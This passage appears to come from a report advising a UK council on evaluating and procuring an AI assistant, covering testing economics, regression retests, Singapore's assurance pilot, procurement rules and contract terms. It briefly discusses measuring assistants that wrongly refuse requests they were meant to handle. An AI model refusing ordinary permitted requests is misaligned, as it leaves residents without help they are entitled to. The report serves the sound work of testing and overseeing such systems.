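If the system had a 70% chance of being bad before the test, the council would be wrong to buy it even after a pass, because that chance would still be 34%. With these figures, the test is worth its cost when the chance of a bad system is between about 10% and 57%. The council therefore needs only a rough idea of whether the purchase is nearly certain to work, nearly certain to fail, or somewhere in between.

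A test this accurate can be quite small. If a bad assistant answers 80% of questions correctly and a good one 90%, a test of 50 unrelated questions with a pass mark of 43 would fail about 81% of bad assistants and 12% of good ones. A test of 100 questions with a pass mark of 86 would fail about 92% and 7%. If there is a 30% chance that the assistant is bad, the extra 50 questions would be worth about £23,000, far more than the cost of an officer's time to write and mark them. They would be worth much less if they resembled the first 50 and left out the kinds of question that residents find hardest to put into words.

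The calculation assumes that the council can only buy the system or not buy it. In practice, the council could often repair a system that failed, which makes testing more valuable. Testing is worth less once the council has signed a contract. If it then had to pay £60,000 to leave, the expected result would fall by £18,600, because 31% of systems would fail the test.

### Retesting after a change

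Suppliers often update their models, sometimes without a new version number (Commey, 2026, *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*). Commey recommends a regression set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* also asks UK public bodies to retest whenever a model changes.

The council's own changes can also cause faults. Commey replaced task-specific prompts with a more general "improved" one and tested it on a small model, Llama 3 8B. The model followed general instructions better, but it passed fewer tests on answering questions about supplied documents (12 out of 15, down from 14) and extracting details from text (18 out of 20, down from 20). Further tests suggested that the general rules conflicted with the task instructions. Differences of two cases could easily be due to chance, but they are a good reason to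 rerun the tests even after an edit that looks harmless.

A set of 100 questions will reveal a large fault but may not confirm a small one. Suppose an update turns ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. The score falls by six points, which could easily be chance, but officers should still read all 14 changed answers. If three of the new errors involve the same deduction, they have found something to fix, even if the overall fall is due to chance.

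The council can choose what to retest based on what changed. New benefit rates require checks of the retriever and the affected questions, while a new model requires running the whole regression set. If the council can return to the old version, a false alarm does little harm, so it can retest even after updates that are probably safe.

### Singapore's pilot with 17 deployers

The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how organisations test finished systems. They paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Every system had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed it. They published the findings on 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance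 Roundtable*.

The systems came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for staff and five for outside users, and most kept a person involved in the work. The deployers worried most about inaccurate or unreliable answers, then about breaking existing regulations or internal rules, and then about harmful content.

Testers chose their methods according to the risk. They used standard benchmarks for general risks, such as toxic content, data disclosure and security, but not to check whether answers from a deployer's own documents were accurate and complete. For that, most wrote or collected test data for the particular system, as the council's officers did. They used red teaming where an attacker, possibly one of the organisation's own staff, might adapt over several messages. They also generated large numbers of unusual but innocent requests to cover rare situations.

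Several cases resemble the council's. For a road safety chatbot that used RAG, the testing firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the chatbot's source document. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its virtual assistant wrongly refused to help, so it measured the share of refused requests that the assistant was meant to handle and that the retrieved text covered. One firm tested the assistant for six kinds of unsafe content, and another simulated a wide range of passengers' questions. Changi General Hospital had old records that its tester could use to check summaries of medical reports, but most deployers had little historical data.

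Testers used language models as judges for 14 systems, human reviewers for 13 and fixed rules for 10. They used smaller models to grade in only four cases, though the AI Verify Foundation expects these models to be more popular in large tests because they are simple and cheap.

The organisers drew four lessons:

- Spend time at the start deciding which risks matter for this use, and leave out the others.
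- Expect to create test data, because nobody has the right set to hand.
- Check the steps inside the system as well as its final answers.
- Use language models as judges, but have people check their marks.

The pilot is good evidence of what practitioners find workable, but not of how well the tests worked, because nobody compared the results with failures in later use, or the tested systems with similar untested ones. The organisers wanted to encourage a market for testing, and the testing firms stood to gain from one. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the matching scheme, which the organisers have since continued under a new name.

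After consulting more than 60 companies, IMDA turned the lessons into voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They cover five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks through prompts. A deployer first decides which of these apply and sets its own pass marks. It then tests the system's outputs and, particularly when the outputs are poor, its components. Finally, it compares the results with the pass marks and decides what to fix.

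IMDA doesn't set a single pass mark for all systems, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Its list of recommended public benchmarks is useful mainly for showing which risks they don't cover. IMDA suggests MLCommons' general safety test for undesirable content in Western countries, and several sets of prompt attacks. It suggests none for biased decisions, which depend on what counts as fair in each use, or for data leaks, which depend on what data the system can access. The council would have to write its own tests for both, such as the search for a fictional claimant's address.

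### Public-sector buying rules

None of the following rules apply to a British council, but they show what public buyers elsewhere have asked for.

| | US federal agencies | California state bodies | New Zealand agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before buying** | Test proposed products where practicable | Assess the risk, and consult the state technology department if it is moderate or high | Set evaluation criteria, pre-conditions and an exit strategy |
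| **Data for the buyer's tests** | The agency's own, hidden from the supplier | Not specified | Not specified |
| **After signature** | Evaluate regularly, for example every quarter | A contract manager monitors the risks continuously | Manage the contract throughout its life |
| **When the product changes** | Consider requiring notice, pass marks for new versions and a way back to the old one | Consult again if the change was not part of the first review | Not specified |

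The US rules are the most detailed on testing. Under M-25-22, test data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and suppliers must give agencies enough access and time to finish their tests. The rules don't cover common commercial products with some AI inside, such as an ordinary word processor. OMB's December 2025 memo adds to M-25-22 and will lapse after two years unless OMB extends it.

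The newest US rule comes from the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency's contract clause took effect on 19 October, though officials could use it earlier. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any significant change that makes a model more biased or less accurate, or weakens its safeguards.

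That deadline appears to let a contractor report the change after it has happened, by which time residents could already be getting worse answers. It also leaves the supplier to judge whether its model has got worse. According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, an earlier draft would have required 30 days' written notice before a contractor added or replaced a model. Will mentions only the seven-day rule in the October version. Advance notice of every new version would be more useful to the council, which could then run its own tests before the switch.

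The State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* focuses on who must review a purchase, and it requires a risk assessment even for low-risk products. It also covers generative AI that an agency did not set out to buy, such as a feature disclosed by a bidder or added by a supplier to an existing contract. The council could easily miss a later addition, such as a chatbot that a familiar supplier adds to software the council already uses.

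The New Zealand Government's *Procurement and GenAI* asks agencies to consider first whether AI is the best solution. It suggests procurement methods that involve more discussion between buyer and supplier, such as competitive dialogue, and warns that a free product may become expensive as its use grows. It specifies no tests, which gives small agencies flexibility but little help in deciding whether a product works.

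### Contract terms that make testing possible

The council needs these terms in the contract before it signs:

- **Access.** The supplier provides a test account with the same model version, settings and filters as the live service, at an agreed price. It permits red teaming and does not train on the council's test questions.
- **Notice of changes.** The supplier gives 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, its filters or the company that runs it. It can make urgent security fixes sooner, but must report them the same day.
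- **Fixed versions.** The council can choose a dated version, keep it for at least 60 days after a replacement appears, and go back to it if the replacement fails the council's tests. If no acceptable version remains, the council can leave without a penalty.
- **Right to publish.** The council can publish its methods and results, after giving the supplier a short time to fix any security weakness.

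M-25-22 is weaker on publication. Under it, suppliers can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the agency gets no right to publish them. If the results weren't published, other councils would learn nothing from the test, and residents couldn't judge the assistant for themselves.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* also recommends asking suppliers to disclose their models' limitations, agreeing how both sides will respond to incidents, pricing the trial separately from the live service, and preparing for public records requests. A council's promise to keep its results secret could conflict with transparency law.

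A fixed version may keep a security weakness that the supplier has since repaired, and the supplier will eventually withdraw it. The 60 days are meant to give the council time to test, rather than a reason to avoid every update.

A small council may struggle to change a large supplier's standard contract. It could prefer a supplier that already offers dated versions to all its customers, even if another model scores a point or two higher. It could also build the assistant so that its engineers can replace the model without rebuilding the search and filters.

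### The case for sharing tests

Some buyers will object that a council wastes public money if it repeats a supplier's tests. The supplier has more specialists and far more computing power, and if 100 councils buy the same model, each will pay for tests that give much the same results.

The earlier calculation partly supports this view. If the supplier has honestly reported a pass in a test as good as the council's own, the chance that the system is bad falls from 30% to about 9%. A second, independent test would then cost £20,000 but add only about £16,500 to the expected result. Repeating the supplier's exact questions would be worth even less, because a bad system that passed them once would probably pass again.

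But a supplier that tests only the model can't find faults in the council's documents or search. If its test caught 40% of the systems that would be bad for this council, a pass would reduce the chance of a bad system only to about 22%. The council's own test would then be worth about £73,000 before subtracting its cost.

M-25-22 allows an agency to let the supplier run the tests when that is the most suitable arrangement, but the agency must watch closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or reproduce the results. This could suit a council with no engineers, though the council would have to show the supplier its test questions and write new ones for the next test.

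Small buyers can also share the work. If ten councils each ran a £20,000 test, they would spend £200,000 in total. If they shared one £20,000 test of the model and each spent £5,000 testing their own documents and search, the total would be £70,000, or £7,000 each. M-25-22 ordered a shared online collection of purchasing tools for federal agencies, including standard contract clauses and the prices agencies had negotiated. Councils could add test questions, stored attacks and marked answers to a similar collection, as long as they kept some questions secret from suppliers.

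If the shared test misses a fault, all ten councils may launch assistants with that fault, each reassured that the other nine found no problem either. Councils can reduce this risk by taking turns to write new questions and by reporting failures in live use to the group. On balance, it makes sense for small councils to share tests of the model and keep testing their finished systems separately.

### A test plan for the council

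The council should run the cheapest tests that could end the purchase first:

1. Before inviting bids, write down the harms to avoid, the pass marks and the rule for choosing a supplier. Estimate what a good and a bad assistant would be worth, and how likely a bad one is. If no test result could change the decision to buy, spend the money on checking the documents and monitoring the live service.
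2. Ask neighbouring councils for test questions, results and contract wording. Write local questions to fill the gaps, including some with missing facts and some that the documents can't answer.
3. Ask each supplier for its model card, the exact version it tested, its red-team instructions and the results it left out. Use these and public scores to cut the list to three.
4. Try a few dozen tuning questions on those three through trial accounts, and drop any model that can't apply a passage it has been given. Keep the best two.
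5. Compare the two on the 400 evaluation questions, have officers check the LLM judge on a random sample of both models' answers, and apply the rule from step 1.
6. Sign only when the contract includes access for testing, notice of changes, fixed versions and the right to publish. Include a way out if the finished assistant fails.
7. Remove outdated documents, build the assistant and score its retriever. Then test complete answers on fresh questions, because the 400 have already helped to choose the model.
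8. Have officers, claimants and outside testers attack the finished assistant. Fix what they find, rerun the attacks, and count the harmless questions that it now refuses.
9. Run the trial with 200 people acting out scenarios, and delay the launch if those using the assistant do clearly worse than those using the existing web pages.
10. Compare all the results with the pass marks from step 1, and decide whether to launch, launch only for phone staff, or go back and repair. Publish the results with the version number.
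11. After launch, mark a random sample of real answers every month. Rerun the regression set before accepting a new model and after any change to the instructions, filters or documents. Return to the last good version if the new one fails.
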